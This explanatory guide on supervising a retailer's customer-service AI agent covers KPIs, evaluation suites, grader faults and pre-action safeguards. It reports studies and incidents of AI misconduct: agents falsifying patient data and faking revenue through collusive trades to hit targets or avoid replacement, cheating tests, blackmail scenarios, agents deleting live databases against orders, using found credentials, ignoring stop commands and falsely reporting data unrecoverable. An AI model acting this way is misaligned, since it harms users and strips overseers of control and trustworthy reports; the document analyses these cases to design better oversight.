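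If the retailer kept 20 separate charts for different languages, products and regions, it would get a false alarm about every four months even if nothing changed. Complaints are also too rare to be informative in a small group. Among 100 Turkish conversations, the usual number is two, and the chart would signal only at seven. Managers can also make separate charts only for the groups they have thought of and recorded.

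### When a KPI becomes a target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated more generally, as the claim that a measure stops being reliable when people make it a target. A KPI is useful because it normally moves with something harder to measure, such as good service. Once an organisation rewards the KPI itself, the easiest way to raise it may have little to do with good service.

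If employees revise an agent's instructions every month and keep the version with the highest satisfaction score, they may end up with an agent that pays refunds too readily, even if the agent doesn't know about the satisfaction target.

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a customer-service department with this weakness. One customer approached five agents in turn and asked for compensation without mentioning earlier payments. Each agent could pay up to $20 without approval. A staff handbook capped the total at $40 per customer per quarter, but no software enforced the cap. The simulation calculated customer satisfaction from the money paid, adding two points for a sufficient payment and subtracting one if the agent paid nothing.

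In 47 of 60 runs with ten models, payments that were each within an agent's limit together exceeded the cap. The runs are weaker evidence that the agents were gaming the score. The agent that crossed the cap had searched the policy in only about an eighth of the runs that exceeded it, so many agents may not have known the rule. But searching the policy took simulated time that counted against their speed targets. The agents exceeded the cap in 26 of 30 runs under strong pressure and 21 of 30 under mild pressure. Even the mild version rewarded payments, so the experiment doesn't show what the agents would have done without the score.

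Speed can mislead in the same way. In another of these experiments, AI reviewers had to check a colleague's mistaken explanation of a service outage. When the colleague was a vice-president with power over the reviewer's staffing and performance ratings, reviewers looked at the least evidence and got the cause wrong in 37.5% of cases, compared with 19–24% when the colleague was an intern or had no title. They also finished fastest and missed the fewest deadlines, so a manager who tracked only closing times would have rated these reviews the best.

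#### Agents that break rules to reach a target

Some agents falsify results when they can't reach a target honestly. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduces ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 simulated work tasks in which a KPI conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. MiniMax M2.7 labelled the other 25 patients' test results as data errors and overwrote them with values that qualified. The run would have looked like a success to a reviewer who saw only the recruitment KPI.

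Each task had one version that demanded the result and another that only described the KPI and why it mattered. Across both versions, the share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 (80 runs) to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. GPT-5.5's rate was 21.2%, and nine of the 12 models had rates of at least 25%. Newer models were not reliably better. In nine comparisons with an earlier model from the same family, the rate fell in five and rose in four, although only the increases for GPT and Grok were clearly larger than chance.

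The researchers designed the tasks to make cheating possible and tempting, and AI models judged the results without human checks, so these percentages are not estimates of how often agents cheat at work. Context also made a large difference. Agents manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in 4.5% of runs of a very similar task for a grant renewal.

More recent models behave in similar ways. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), agents running competing firms in a simulated coffee trade did not trade with their rivals when their only goal was profit. The researchers then told two coffee roasters that they would be replaced unless they reached $20,000 of revenue in 30 days. In all three runs where GPT-6 Astra ran both firms, they sold each other equal amounts of coffee at about 60 times the market price, and each recorded $30,000 of revenue.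 When Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the rival firm, it refused the same kind of deal in all three runs.

#### Ways to reduce the incentive

A clear instruction can greatly reduce cheating. In the coffee simulation, one sentence that warned of an audit or prohibited fraud stopped the inflated trades. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave coding agents a test that contradicted the written specification. Five models cheated to pass it in 88% of runs. When a sentence stated whether the test or the specification had priority, no model cheated in 280 runs, and the agent reported the conflict in 279 of them. But ODCV-Bench also stated its rules in the agents' instructions, and most models still broke some of them. It probably helps to say what the agent should do when it can't reach the target within the rules.

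Choosing a better KPI is less dependable. When Sugiura and colleagues set a profit target and revalued each firm's stock at market prices, the inflated trades became rare. But the two GPT-6 Astra agents then stopped selling one type of coffee to shops, which influenced the market price used in the revaluation. A limit that software enforces is harder to get round. After Ma and colleagues had an AI agent repair the controls in their customer-service simulation, the total stayed within the cap in all 20 new runs. They tested the repair on only one model.

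### When someone has to read the cases

The retailer can tell from KPIs alone how many conversations its agent handled, how much it paid out, whether complaints jumped after Tuesday's update and whether success rates differ between languages. Someone has to read cases to find out why a figure changed, whether the agent followed the rules and whether it is causing harm that nobody reports. A stable complaint rate is not evidence that a 1% fault is absent.

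The retailer can also check the KPI itself by reading cases. Suppose the software counts 160 of 200 randomly chosen conversations (80%) as solved at first contact. An employee reads all 200 and finds that 24 of those 160 customers still had their problem, so the true rate in the sample is 68%. If the KPI rises to 90% over the next few months while the employee's figure stays near 68%, the agent has become better at producing conversations that the software counts as solved, but customers are no better off.

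## What can an evaluation suite establish without a human watching?

An evaluation suite can establish whether an agent still handles the situations people have turned into tests, and how consistently. Software runs the tests, so nobody has to watch. A good score is much weaker evidence about situations nobody has thought of, and it can mislead if the tests are unrealistic, the scoring is faulty or someone has tuned the agent to pass.

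### Building the tests

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. The retailer could take them from complaints and the traces its Friday reader marked as faulty.

The agent does the tasks in a copy of the retailer's systems, with invented orders and a payment tool that moves no money. A second language model plays the customer, following a brief such as "your mug arrived broken and you want your €18 back". Software restores the copy to its original state before each run, because traces of one run can affect the next. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, for example, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the history of earlier attempts.

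A task is clear enough if two experts would independently agree on whether a run passed. Anthropic also advises writing a reference solution, to prove the task is solvable, and including both cases where the agent should act and cases where it shouldn't. If every simulated customer were owed a refund, for example, an agent that refunded everyone would get full marks.

Anthropic's example of a refund test combines several kinds of scoring. Software checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. It also checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, paid no more than $100 and sent a confirmation. An AI model then judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and relied on the policy it had looked up.

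The retailer also has to set a pass threshold. Anthropic expects a score of nearly 100% on things the agent already does well, so a drop is a sign that something has broken. But requiring exactly 100% could block most releases of a good agent. Suppose the suite has 50 tasks, the software runs each one five times, and the agent succeeds in 99% of runs. The chance that all 250 runs succeed is 0.99^250, or about 8%.

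It could accept 97% overall but allow no breach of certain rules, such as the ban on giving one customer's address to another. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scores 657 simulated business workflows in a similar way. An agent gets partial credit for each objective it completes, but scores zero on a workflow if it breaches any rule. In September 2026 the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 68.5%, but completed every objective without a breach in only 41.6% of workflows.

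The retailer reruns the suite whenever someone changes the agent's model, instructions or tools. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) reports that engineers at the video-editing company Descript replay real users' projects for each model change and get results on quality, cost, speed and errors in under six hours.

### Turning an audited failure into a test

Suppose the Friday reader finds that the agent refunded the same mug twice because the customer's second email came from a different address. An employee copies the case into the test system, replaces the personal data, and includes the order record and policy text as they stood that day. The correct end state is a single refund of €18.

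The employee first runs the test on the unchanged agent. If the agent never fails, the test has not reproduced the fault. Once the test reproduces the fault, the employee revises the instructions and runs it again, many times if the fault is intermittent. An unrepaired agent that makes the error in one run out of ten would still pass five runs in a row 59% of the time. The employee needs about 29 runs in a row without the error to be 95% confident that the error rate has fallen below one in ten.

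The test then stays in the suite, so the retailer will notice if a later change brings the fault back. The suite should also include a test in which a customer bought two mugs, both arrived broken, and the second refund is owed. Otherwise the employee might fix the double payment by making the agent refuse any second refund request.

### Why one success rate is not enough

If an agent succeeds in 95% of runs and the runs are independent, it succeeds eight times in a row only 66% of the time (0.95^8). So if eight customers report the same kind of broken mug, there is about a one in three chance that at least one of them gets the wrong result. For a 95% chance of getting all eight right, the agent would have to succeed in 99.4% of runs.

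*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent runs of the same task, averaged across tasks. The benchmark simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The simulated customer's instructions allow only one correct outcome, so software can score a run by comparing the final database with the expected one and checking that the agent gave the customer the necessary information.

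If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. For example, if the agent succeeds in nine of ten runs, there are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten, and nine of those leave out the failure. The estimate of pass^8 is therefore 9/45, or 20%. Ten runs give only a rough figure for one task, but the errors tend to cancel out across many tasks.

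Programmers often use the opposite measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits code because a programmer can test several attempts and keep one that works, whereas a customer gets only one attempt.

In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs of the retail tasks. When a task was run eight times, GPT-4o succeeded in all eight about 25% of the time. That rate would have been about 2% if every task had been equally hard. It was higher because the model solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

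The retailer should therefore look at each task's results as well as the average. An agent with a 95% average might always fail the same 5% of tasks, and the retailer could pass those requests to an employee. Or it might fail every task 5% of the time, in which case no particular kind of request stands out as one to pass on.

More recent versions of the test are harder. *τ-knowledge* has agents handle banking requests, for which they must search 698 documents to find the right procedures. When Sierra, the customer-service software company where *τ-bench* originated, released it in March 2026, the best model passed 25.5% of tasks on a single run and 9.3% four times in a row. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. Qwen3.8 Max now has the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, at 51.3%, but that score doesn't measure repeated success on the same task. Leading models exceed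 80% on single runs of the older shop, airline and telecoms tasks, which are probably more similar to the retailer's refunds.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on every task in two benchmarks, one of them the airline customer-service part of *τ-bench*. From the oldest models to the newest, accuracy rose much more than reliability, which the researchers calculated from the agents' consistency, their robustness to changed conditions and how well their stated confidence predicted success. On the customer-service tasks, the agents' most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund.

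Most of the models performed well when the researchers made tools fail, but many did worse when they reworded the same request. The retailer should therefore test each complaint in several wordings. Passi and Singh's biologists had a similar concern about their own tests, since an agent that succeeds with one scientist's carefully written instructions may not succeed with a colleague's.

### The right answer by the wrong method

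An agent can break the rules and still leave the database in the correct state. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring would pass an agent that returned an item without the explicit customer confirmation that the shop's policy requires.

The fruit-fly case that Passi and Singh observed is a more serious example. The laboratory was building tests of whether agents could do ordinary research tasks acceptably. In this test, the agent had to compare the flies' movement with a light on and off, using tracking software's estimates of each fly's forward speed in every frame of a video.

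The agent produced a tidy file with values inside the test's tolerance, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had chosen one fly with a lot of labelled data and, in effect, copied that fly's data to stand for all the others, instead of averaging each fly's speeds separately. The values passed because the other flies' average happened to be similar. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same shortcut could have produced a badly wrong answer with other flies, and it discarded the variation between flies that made the comparison scientifically meaningful.

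An evaluation suite can also score the agent's steps, but Anthropic warns against requiring an exact sequence, because agents often find valid methods that the test's designers did not expect. In one flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution, but failed the test as written. Anthropic concludes that it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the steps it took.

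Anthropic's own refund test requires an identity check, so this advice conflicts with the fly case less than it seems to. Some steps matter in themselves, so the retailer should fail a run in which the agent opens another customer's order. Other steps are only one way of reaching the result, and the retailer has no reason to care whether the agent reads the refund policy before or after the order record.

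Better test data can also expose a shortcut. If four flies moved at 5, 10, 15 and 50 millimetres per second, their average speed would be 20, which isn't close to the speed of any single fly. Checking the result alone would then catch an agent that used one fly to represent the group. But a designer probably wouldn't think to choose such speeds until someone had read the agent's steps and discovered the shortcut.

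### Faulty tests and faulty graders

Tests can contain errors. The results page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, hosted by Princeton University, reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have problems such as wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. When Rabanser and colleagues left these tasks out, the models' accuracy rose significantly.

Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench. An Anthropic researcher found several faults, including a scoring rule that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. After researchers fixed the faults and gave the agent a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%.

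Errors can also make an agent look better than it is. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes an Anthropic engineer who was about to report that a newer model had improved substantially. He read the traces first and found that the model had started limiting the number of results in its database queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the test software. Much of the improvement disappeared when he fixed the defect.

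Judging tone or the clarity of an explanation usually takes an AI grader, which makes different kinds of errors. According to *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026), AI graders are known to favour their own output and may prefer an answer because of its position or length. Bousetouane, who works for the company behind the ProofAgent software, proposes a panel of AI graders that vote again when they disagree. This may catch one grader's mistake, but it will not help if all the graders share the same bias.

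Even a small grader error rate distorts the score of a good agent. Suppose the retailer's agent succeeds in 95% of runs, and the grader catches every failure but wrongly fails 3% of the successes. The reported score is then about 92%, and more than a third of the reported failures are the grader's mistakes. Employees will discover these mistakes when they investigate the failures. Nobody investigates a run that passed, so a failure wrongly graded as a success can go unnoticed for much longer. Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts, letting the graders answer "Unknown", and using a separate grader for each criterion.

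### Tests that do not match real use

An agent can do well in clean conditions and badly with real customers. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* includes customer-service tasks in which a simulated customer speaks to the agent aloud. Voice agents from three companies completed 31–51% of tasks when the sound was clear and nobody interrupted, but only 26–38% with accents, background noise, poor connections and interruptions. Text agents that reason before replying completed about 85%, so a retailer that tested its agent in writing and then put it on the telephone could badly overestimate how well it would perform.

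The same problem can affect written tests. Real customers misremember their order numbers, complain about two parcels in one message, or change their minds halfway through. A simulated customer may do none of this unless the test writer includes it in the brief.

The model may also recognise that it is in a test, perhaps because the customers' names are obviously invented or their order numbers run from 1001 to 1050. If it then behaves more carefully than usual, the score will be too high. This matters most in tests of misconduct, which measure what the agent chooses to do. An agent that misreads the refund policy will probably misread it whether or not it recognises the test.

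Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) guarded against one version of this problem in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic had already published these scenarios, so the researchers used models whose initial training came too early to include them. The scenarios were still unrealistic, and the researchers think that Claude treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in fiction. Artificial tests can therefore also make a model look worse than it would be at work.

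### Better scores without better behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in dilemmas similar to those in the test. The model's rate of misconduct in the test fell from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

But training on such cases did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits of other situations. The researchers consider this training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

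Another kind of training generalized better. The researchers trained the model on examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. This improved the test score just as much with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in a broader assessment. So a rising test score may reflect a real improvement, but checking whether it does requires different tests.

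These experiments involved training older models, whereas the retailer would mostly edit instructions, but it could still make the same mistake. If an employee adds the sentence "check for earlier refunds when a customer writes from a new email address", the agent may pass the test and still pay a refund twice when someone uses a new telephone number. The retailer should keep some variations of each fault away from whoever edits the instructions, and use them only to check the finished agent.

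An evaluation suite also has to keep the test answers out of the agent's instructions. In December 2025 the maintainers of the Princeton leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* withdrew one agent's results because the agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its test sets private to prevent gaming.

### What people can stop checking

An evaluation suite can replace most of the repeated human checking for known failures. If a trace takes three minutes to read, checking 250 runs by hand would take 12.5 hours. A retailer that did this after each of 18 agent changes in a year would spend 225 hours. With a suite, employees need to read only the failures and some of the passes, though they must also update the tests as products and policies change.

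Teams that use an evaluation suite still need to read real conversations. The tasks in the suite are not a random sample of the agent's work, so even a perfect score is not an estimate of its fault rate in use. The suite tests for many past faults but may not test for any that appear later. Anthropic advises teams to read a sample of traces every week as well as running automated tests, and Rabanser and colleagues likewise want their measures to complement human oversight and monitoring.

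Suppose the retailer starts selling mugs in pairs, and a customer asks for half the price back because one arrived broken. No test covers this, because it sold only single mugs when employees wrote the suite. The agent might refund the whole pair or refund nothing, and its score would stay at 98% either way. The retailer would find out only when the customer complained or someone read the conversation.

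## Which failures cannot wait for an audit?

An audit comes too late when nobody can undo the harm, when the harm grows large between reviews, when a single error can severely harm one person, or when an outsider is deliberately manipulating the agent. These cases need a safeguard that works before or during the agent's action, though not necessarily a person watching every case. In two of the best-known recent incidents, a person watching would have had only seconds to react, and narrower permissions or a delay before deletion would have been more useful.

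### Stakes, reversibility and affordances

The non-profit Partnership on AI brings together AI companies, academics and civil society groups. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends software that follows an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or alerts a person. How much of this an agent needs depends on three factors:

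- Stakes are how serious the consequences of a failure could be. They are high if the agent handles sensitive data or affects someone's health, and low if it schedules meetings.
- Reversibility is how easily someone can correct a failure after the agent has acted.
- Affordances are what the agent's design allows it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in subtler ways than one with a fixed workflow.

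The examples of irreversible actions are financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending communications. By that standard, nearly everything the retailer's agent does is irreversible, since it sends a message in every conversation. But the retailer can correct a wrong delivery date with a second message, while it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address. The criteria are therefore more useful for judging single actions than a whole agent. It also matters who bears the loss. If the agent wrongly pays a refund, the retailer probably won't get the money back, but the loss falls on the retailer itself and is at most €50.

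Speed can turn small, correctable errors into a large loss, though it is not one of the three factors. Digital Today describes a drinks manufacturer whose AI system failed to recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production, which led to hundreds of thousands of excess units. Someone could presumably have cancelled the first order at little cost.

Estimates of detection delay usually assume that a fault affects a steady share of cases. Manipulation can also break that assumption, because someone who discovers a message that produces an undeserved refund will use it again and may publish it. If 500 people tried it over a weekend and each received €50, the retailer would lose €25,000 before the Friday reading, whereas the 1% fault in earlier examples could cost it at most €1,250 in a week.

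### Three deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from the software platform Replit. The agent could run commands on the app's live database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which barred any changes, but the agent deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent later wrote that it had destroyed months of work "in seconds", which is the only indication of how long the deletion took.

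Lemkin wasn't watching; according to an article reposted in the University of Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he returned to the project and found the data gone. A person who had to approve every database command could have refused the deletion, but someone following the agent's work on a screen would probably have been too late to stop it. The freeze was evidently an instruction that the agent could disregard because no software enforced it.

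The agent also told Lemkin, falsely, that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back. He later recovered it. The Stack notes that he seemed to believe the agent, although Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. He later told Fortune that, knowing better now, he would have challenged the agent's claim. Replit's chief executive said that the company had since separated development databases from live ones and improved its rollback system.

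Restoring the data took longer in the second case. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the coding agent Cursor was doing a routine task on 24 April 2026 in a test environment for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send a deletion command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's live database. The command deleted the database in nine seconds.

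PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, says in an account reproduced by Readwise that he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The outage still lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Finding the damage almost at once did not prevent the outage, and a Friday audit would not have prevented it either.

An approval step might have stopped the deletion, though less reliably than it seems. The command identified the storage volume only by a string of letters and digits, so an approver would have seen that the agent was trying to delete something, but not that the target was the live database.

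Railway explained the incident in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offered narrower ones. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but when a program sent the same command, Railway deleted the volume immediately and offered no undo. Crane at first believed his newest usable backup was three months old. Railway later recovered all the data and said the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. It now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs as well.

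The victim of the third deletion watched it happen. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email and told it to confirm before acting. The agent had worked on a small test inbox, but it started deleting messages in bulk from her full inbox. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she typed orders to stop. The agent kept deleting messages, and she couldn't halt it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

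Ahmed reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026) that Yue called it a "rookie mistake", and that the instruction that had worked in the test failed because the real inbox was too large. When a session gets too long for a model, the software may condense the earlier part, which can remove an instruction. A person watching could stop this agent only with a control that cut it off, because asking it to stop did not work.

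These cases show that watching the agent, noticing a problem early and giving it firm instructions can all fail. They can't be used to estimate how often agents do such damage, because they became news for being spectacular. Most of the details also come from the users and companies involved.

### When later repair is possible

Wrong information from a support chatbot is usually easier to repair. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. According to CMSWire, the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and in 2024 ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

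The money covered most of the loss, although Moffatt waited more than a year for it. An auditor could have found the error by comparing the chatbot's answers with the fare policy, and the airline could then have paid every customer it had misled.

A false answer can spread faster than a correction. CMSWire reports that the AI support agent for the coding tool Cursor told developers they could use only one device per subscription, a policy it had invented. The company could correct the answer for each customer, but the story spread quickly among developers and some cancelled their subscriptions.

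### Severe harm and mild legal categories

Some conversations may do harm that no payment can repair. In 2026 several US states sued OpenAI over what ChatGPT had allegedly said to vulnerable people. Florida sued first, in June, alleging that the company aggressively marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks (Fortune, 2026).

Eight more states sued on 14 October under their consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities. Iowa's petition also cites lawsuits by bereaved families (Opsahl, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*,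 2026). In one, parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their child's suicide. In another, parents say it told their teenage son that a combination of drugs was safe, and that he died as a result.

These are allegations, and the courts have not yet decided whether ChatGPT caused any of this harm. In a statement reproduced in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. It added that "no system can be perfect" and that it would work with experts on further safeguards. It also wants state policies to cover the whole industry. In June it had said that its safeguards direct people in difficulty to "real-world resources and trusted human contacts" (Associated Press, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026).

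These cases don't involve the EU AI Act. But if a company offered a general chatbot in the EU and consistently excluded high-risk uses, the chatbot would normally be a limited-risk system, like the retailer's agent. (The Act has separate rules for the underlying models.) The legal category depends on the system's intended purpose, so a company can't use it to judge how badly a particular conversation might end. If a person in crisis writes to a chatbot on Monday, a reviewer who reads the exchange on Friday may improve the chatbot for others but will probably be too late to help that person.

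### What can act in time

#### Preset limits

A preset limit works fastest because software blocks the action whatever the agent's reasons for attempting it. A token restricted to the test environment would have kept the PocketOS agent away from the live database. The limit has to be in the software, unlike Lemkin's code freeze and Yue's request for confirmation, which were only instructions.

A limit on each action also does not limit the total. If the retailer's agent paid €50 in each of the week's 2,500 conversations, it would pay out €125,000 without exceeding its cap. The retailer also needs limits on refunds per customer and per day. Even these would not stop an occasional wrong refund of €18. Srikumar, who led the work on the Partnership on AI report, says that constraints alone "assume you can predict failures", and that monitoring is for the failures nobody predicted.

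#### Automated monitoring

Monitoring software could pause refunds if, for instance, 20 customers sent nearly identical complaints within an hour. That pattern would look wrong even if each refund looked fine on its own. But such software usually checks for departures from normal behaviour, so it may miss a fault that was already there when someone defined what was normal.

A language model can judge cases that fixed rules don't cover, but an attacker may be able to fool it. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, warns that if the model reads the same untrusted text as the agent, that text could lead it to rate a dangerous request as low-risk. The guidance recommends that fixed rules make the final decision, with the model's rating as one input. Even without an attacker, such a model misses some cases, as Anthropic's automated check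 did.

Partnership on AI acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as the agent itself, and that a poorly calibrated monitoring system may overwhelm people with alerts or miss critical failures.

#### Delayed execution

With delayed execution, the software accepts a command but carries it out later. In the simplified code that Abdelwahab published, Railway's system calculates when to delete the volume and marks it for deletion at that time. The customer can cancel the deletion until then.

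The delay helps only if someone learns of the action before the delay ends. If the retailer had a 48-hour delay and relied on its Friday reader, an account the agent marked for deletion on Monday would be deleted on Wednesday. Even a ten-day delay would not be enough on its own, because the reader sees only a sample of the traces and would probably miss the one showing the deletion. It is better to notify the person affected, who has a reason to object. Delay is also the wrong safeguard when waiting causes the harm, as it would for a customer who needs urgent help.

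#### Reversal

Backups and rollbacks can repair damage, provided that they work and the agent can't delete them too. In October 2026 the Swedish edition of the television show *The Challenge* lost its finished edit weeks before release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that the backup system had failed, so the team had to recut the season from raw footage. Sources told a Swedish newspaper that an AI agent had deleted the edit, while the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor". The team needed a working backup in either case.

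Backups can't reverse a loss of confidentiality or harm to someone's health, even if the organisation has checked that they work by restoring one in advance.

#### Handover to a person

The agent can also stop and pass a case to an employee. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions alone, notifies an operator of medium-risk ones, and waits for approval before taking high-risk or irreversible ones. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system applies a safe default, such as blocking the action.

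The companion guidance on critical decisions is stricter. Its baseline is that a person approves even low-risk changes, with tighter approval for financial transactions, deletions and external communications. Applied literally, this would mean a person approving every reply and refund from the retailer's agent, and the same guidance warns that reviewing everything leads to rubber-stamping. However, it allows a reviewer to approve a narrow, routine type of operation once and let later cases through, as long as the permission can be revoked and riskier operations are excluded or regularly reconfirmed. The retailer could handle small refunds for damaged goods this way.

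Handing a case to a person fails if the need for one goes undetected or if no one is available. It is also too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds, unless the software holds the action until someone responds.

### The retail agent, action by action

The retailer can now choose a safeguard for each of its agent's tasks. Suppose it also wants the agent to handle requests to delete customer accounts.

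| Action | Why an audit may be too late | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | The reply may disclose personal data or give unsafe advice | Access only to the customer's own records; approved text for safety questions |
| Refunding up to €50 | Many people may repeat a trick before Friday | Limits per refund, per order, per customer and per day |
| Deleting an account | The retailer may be unable to restore the records | Customer confirmation and a 14-day delay |
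| Replying to a customer in distress | One bad reply may do severe harm | Approved text and immediate handover |

Most answers can wait for the audit, because the retailer can correct a wrong delivery date or a misquoted guarantee. Disclosures of other customers' data can't wait, so the order system should verify who the customer is and refuse to show the agent anyone else's records. The agent then can't be talked into revealing them, though this won't help if a thief has logged in as the customer. Answers about safety, such as whether a cracked mug can hold boiling water, can't wait either, so the agent should send text that an employee wrote in advance. Employees may not anticipate every such question, so the Friday reader should look out for new ones.

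For refunds, the payment software should enforce the €50 cap and refuse to refund the same item twice, whatever address the request comes from. If the day's total reaches, say, twice the normal amount, the software should hold further refunds until an employee has checked a few. After a bad delivery day, honest customers might then wait a few hours, but an apology would be enough to put that right. These limits reduce how much the retailer can lose to a trick that spreads online. The audit can deal with the remaining wrong refunds, since each is small and the retailer bears the loss.

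The agent doesn't need the power to delete an account. It can file a request, and the software can send a confirmation link to the email address on record. Once the customer confirms, the software closes the account but keeps the data for 14 days, during which the customer can cancel. EU data protection law requires the retailer to act on a valid erasure request without undue delay and normally to report back within a month, so a 14-day wait should usually be defensible. The main remaining risk is that an attacker who controls the customer's email could confirm the request. Sending a notice to the customer's phone would help, and so would having an employee handle accounts that hold store credit.

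A customer writing about a broken mug may reveal that they are thinking of suicide. This will be rare, but mishandling it could do more harm than all the wrong refunds together. Software should check each incoming message for signs of danger before the agent replies. If it finds any, the agent should stop discussing the order, send approved text with emergency and crisis-line contacts, and pass the conversation to a trained employee. Outside working hours, the text should say when a person will reply, and the software should alert whoever is on call.

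The check should be sensitive, because a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary handover. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of the 2,500 weekly conversations, employees would take over about 12, or fewer than two a day. It would still miss some people, since many describe despair indirectly and a keyword search won't find them. The retailer should test the check with indirect messages and have the Friday reader look through some conversations it passed. The reader may find someone the retailer can still contact, but the check has to work on the day the customer writes.

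## When is real-time human oversight disproportionate?

Real-time human oversight is disproportionate when a cheaper safeguard would prevent about as much harm, or when the supervision costs far more than the harm it prevents. If the hypothetical retailer had an employee approve every conversation, it would spend €10,000 a month to avoid about €1,400 in losses. A small chance of a very large loss can make that spending proportionate, but the retailer cannot measure such a small chance from its logs.

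### The legal test and whom it binds

EU law tests proportionality in three steps. The measure must be suitable, meaning it helps achieve a legitimate aim. It must be necessary, meaning no less burdensome measure would achieve that aim equally well. Finally, its disadvantages must not be excessive relative to the aim. In the 1990 *Fedesa* judgment, the Court of Justice used this test to uphold a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. It accepted that an important aim can justify even heavy losses for businesses, so a high cost does not by itself make a measure disproportionate.

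Requiring an employee to approve every refund could fail at any of the steps. It is hardly suitable if the employee approves requests without reading them, and it is unnecessary if a spending cap would prevent the same losses. It is out of balance if the employee's wages far exceed the losses avoided.

The test binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. It does not directly bind a retailer deciding how to supervise its agent, although the retailer can invoke the test against an overly burdensome law. Private companies encounter proportionality mainly through laws that require more as risk rises. The AI Act, for instance, requires much more of high-risk systems than of others. Article 32 of the GDPR requires companies to protect personal data to a level appropriate to the risk, and lets them consider the cost.

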